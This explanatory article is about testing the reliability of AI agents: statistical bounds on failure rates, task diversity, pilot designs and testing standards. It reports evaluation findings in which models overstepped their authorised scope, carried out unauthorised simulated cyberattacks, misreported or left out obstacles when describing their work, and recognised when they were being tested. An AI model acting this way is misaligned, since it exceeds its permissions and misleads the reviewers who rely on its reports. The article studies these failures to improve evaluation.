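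Computer attacks suit retries unusually well because an attacker can practise on a private copy and see immediately whether an attack works. A success rate far too low for handling refunds may therefore be more than enough for an attacker. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports an internal OpenAI test using recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Retrying would help less if the model fails on the same flaws each time.

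### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose the airline wants to show that its agent fails on fewer than 1% of requests. If the true failure rate is q, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1−q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of q that makes this chance 5%:

(1−q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 300 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the agent's failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. An agent that failed 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure, so the airline has reasonable evidence that its agent fails less often than that. The 300 runs don't support a claim of 99.9% reliability, which would take about 3,000 runs without a failure. The Princeton study planned five runs per task. Even if all five succeeded, the failure rate could be as high as 45% by the same standard.

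Supporting a claim that an agent fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 runs if none fail, 473 if one fails, and 628 if two fail. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure, so a company that insists on a perfect record will often reject agents that meet its requirement.

The runs also have to cover different tasks. Suppose the agent always fails on a particular 2% of requests. If the airline picks 30 requests at random and runs each ten times, there is a 55% chance that all 300 runs succeed. With 300 different requests, that chance is about 0.2%. When every run of a task ends the same way, ten runs give no more information than one, and the bound for 30 tasks is about 10%. When the outcomes of repeated runs have a correlation of 0.5, the formula for the effective number of independent estimates treats the 300 runs as about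 55 independent runs, and the bound is between 5% and 6%.

Repeated runs are still the right way to measure consistency, but an airline with a budget for 300 runs has to choose between repeating each request more times and testing more kinds of request.

High reliability is harder to demonstrate on long tasks. METR's January 2026 suite has 31 tasks of at least eight hours, so an agent that completed all of them could still have a failure rate of about 9%. Timing people just once on each of 300 eight-hour tasks would take 2,400 hours, nearly as long as all the human attempts in the original METR study. An airline testing an agent on its own day-long jobs might not need human times, but someone would still have to establish the correct result for each job.

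Testing alone is impractical for showing that failures are very rare. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the same formula, demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours without a catastrophic error, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power therefore also rely on knowledge of how a system works. The US nuclear regulator, for example, models thousands of ways a reactor could fail. Nobody can yet give a comparable account of how an LLM agent might fail.

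An airline can also limit the damage from an agent's mistakes, for example by having its payment system refuse any single refund above $200 without a manager's approval. This caps the loss from each mistaken refund, so the agent doesn't need as high a success rate. The payment system has to enforce the limit because the agent might not follow an instruction in its prompt.

### Agents at work inside OpenAI

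Test results are useful to the airline only if the agent does about as well in real work. OpenAI's September report on its own research gives some evidence of how agents do outside tests. The company used an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents had succeeded at tasks its researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four- to eight-hour group.

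That figure counts only successful tasks. Even if every task had succeeded, fewer than half would have done so without human intervention. If only 70% had succeeded, the share of all tasks completed unaided would have been below 35%.

An agent with a 50% time horizon of 16 hours on METR's suite should complete well over half of four- to eight-hour tasks without help. But OpenAI's figure doesn't prove that its agents fall short of this, because it measures how often people stepped in, and some of those interventions may have been unnecessary. A researcher who sees an agent going wrong may correct it to save time, even though it might have recovered alone. Others may change their minds partway through about what they want.

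Still, METR's note gives good reasons to expect agents to do worse in real work than in tests. METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Developers also train their models extensively on automatically graded tasks, so any automatically graded benchmark resembles that training. According to the note, to avoid overestimating real performance entirely, METR would in effect have to build more realistic training tasks than the AI companies do, which is hard.

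OpenAI's success rates could be too high or too low. Researchers probably give agents jobs they expect them to handle, which would raise the rate, but they also give them harder jobs as agents improve, which would lower it. The classifier may also make mistakes, and OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose 30 of 100 tasks have an uncertain outcome and 49 of the other 70 succeed. The reported rate would be 70%, but the true rate could be from 49% to 79%.

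OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily even though the agents need supervision. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of model output and processing a day at public prices, and agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. This supports Rabanser and colleagues' distinction: agents can be valuable to experts who can guide them while still being too unreliable to do the same work alone. An airline has less reason to trust its agent if the person supervising it is a customer who doesn't know the refund policy.

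### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an updated model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", and she had the same concern about how it described its work to users (Rai, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, 2026).

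Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in internal tests the model sometimes carried on without asking for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had or had not done. It had also become less "lazy", or less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Jain described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its limits. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at completing complex tasks. A success rate alone would therefore have favoured releasing it.

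Tests of an agent's limits can give very different results. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the shelved model, it reported a new test of whether a model would go beyond its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time.

The UK AI Security Institute found the opposite order in simulated cyberattack scenarios, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack on a software supplier in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs, it went ahead after being told that anything not listed as in scope was off limits. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and said the model's awareness of the simulation could have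 affected its behaviour.

A measured failure rate of 0% means little without the number of runs. After 50 runs without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 6%, and after 1,000 it could be as high as 0.3%. These limits apply only to situations like those tested, so even a million runs of OpenAI's test without a failure would not have ruled out failures in the institute's scenarios.

In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI concludes that the model respects security boundaries and stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol does. The institute's results show that this is not true for every kind of task, at least when the model runs without OpenAI's standard safeguards.

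### The release of GPT-6.2 Astra

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after it shelved the earlier update. The company had also briefly paused training of its most capable systems after security incidents, and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access. Like the airline's refund limit, cutting off access restricts what a model can do without relying on it to behave well.

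GPT-6.2 did not improve on every concern that had led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". According to the card, as quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI says it is investigating the cause, according to Infobae. Because the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, it doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 reports its work better or worse than GPT-6.1 did.

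Leaving obstacles out of an agent's report especially weakens human review. Suppose the refund agent can't open a customer's fare rules, guesses that the ticket is refundable, and reports only that it has prepared the refund. A reviewer relying on that report has no reason to check the fare. Reading the whole trajectory would reveal the failed lookup, but that takes longer, which makes the agent less worthwhile.

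GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. The 3/n bound assumes that an agent behaves the same way in tests and in use. If it is more careful when it recognises a test, its true failure rate could be higher than the bound. Thezvi expects evaluations to become more misleading for this reason, and reads the similar alignment scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. The worry is reasonable, but signs of awareness don't show how much a model changes its behaviour. Recognising a test could also make a model behave worse, since it may be more willing to carry out an attack it believes is simulated. In the UK tests, GPT-6 Astra sometimes justified out-of-scope actions by saying they were harmless.

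### Standards for testing

These test results are shares of attempts or runs, which are more informative than whether a model succeeded once. But a single percentage still doesn't distinguish agent A from agent B. Developers would have to report the results of repeated runs for each task to show the difference.

Draft guidance AI 800-2 from the US standards agency NIST sets out voluntary practices for testing language models on benchmarks, and lists the number of trials per test item among the settings an evaluator can choose. Princeton researchers objected in a March 2026 comment that the draft treats this number mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, along with reports of how results vary on each task. They also asked it to add tests of stated confidence and to have developers say whether a claim about an agent applies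 when it assists people or when it works alone.

Requiring repeated runs is most justified when a developer claims that an agent is consistent. To estimate average accuracy, an evaluator with a fixed budget would often do better to test more tasks once each than to repeat fewer tasks.

The comment also recommends learning from failures in use, as aviation does with its confidential incident reports. Such reports could reveal kinds of failure that no test covered, but they would not give a failure rate without a count of the successful runs.

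Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before they move an agent from a pilot to full use. They warn that developers could optimise for the scores without fixing the underlying problems, and that a company could use good scores to justify releasing an agent too early. They regard such scores as necessary but not sufficient for release.

In a pilot, the airline could have the agent propose a decision on each new refund request while staff decide the same case without seeing the proposal. If a wrong refund costs $500 and staff cost $10 a case, the agent needs a success rate of 98%. A run of 149 different requests without a mistake would support a claim that it meets this rate, but an agent with a true failure rate of 1% would pass that test only 22% of the time. With 1,000 requests, the airline could make the same claim after up to 12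 mistakes, and an agent with a 1% failure rate would pass about 79% of the time. The result would apply to the kinds of request and the version of the agent tested, so a major update to the model would call for another pilot.
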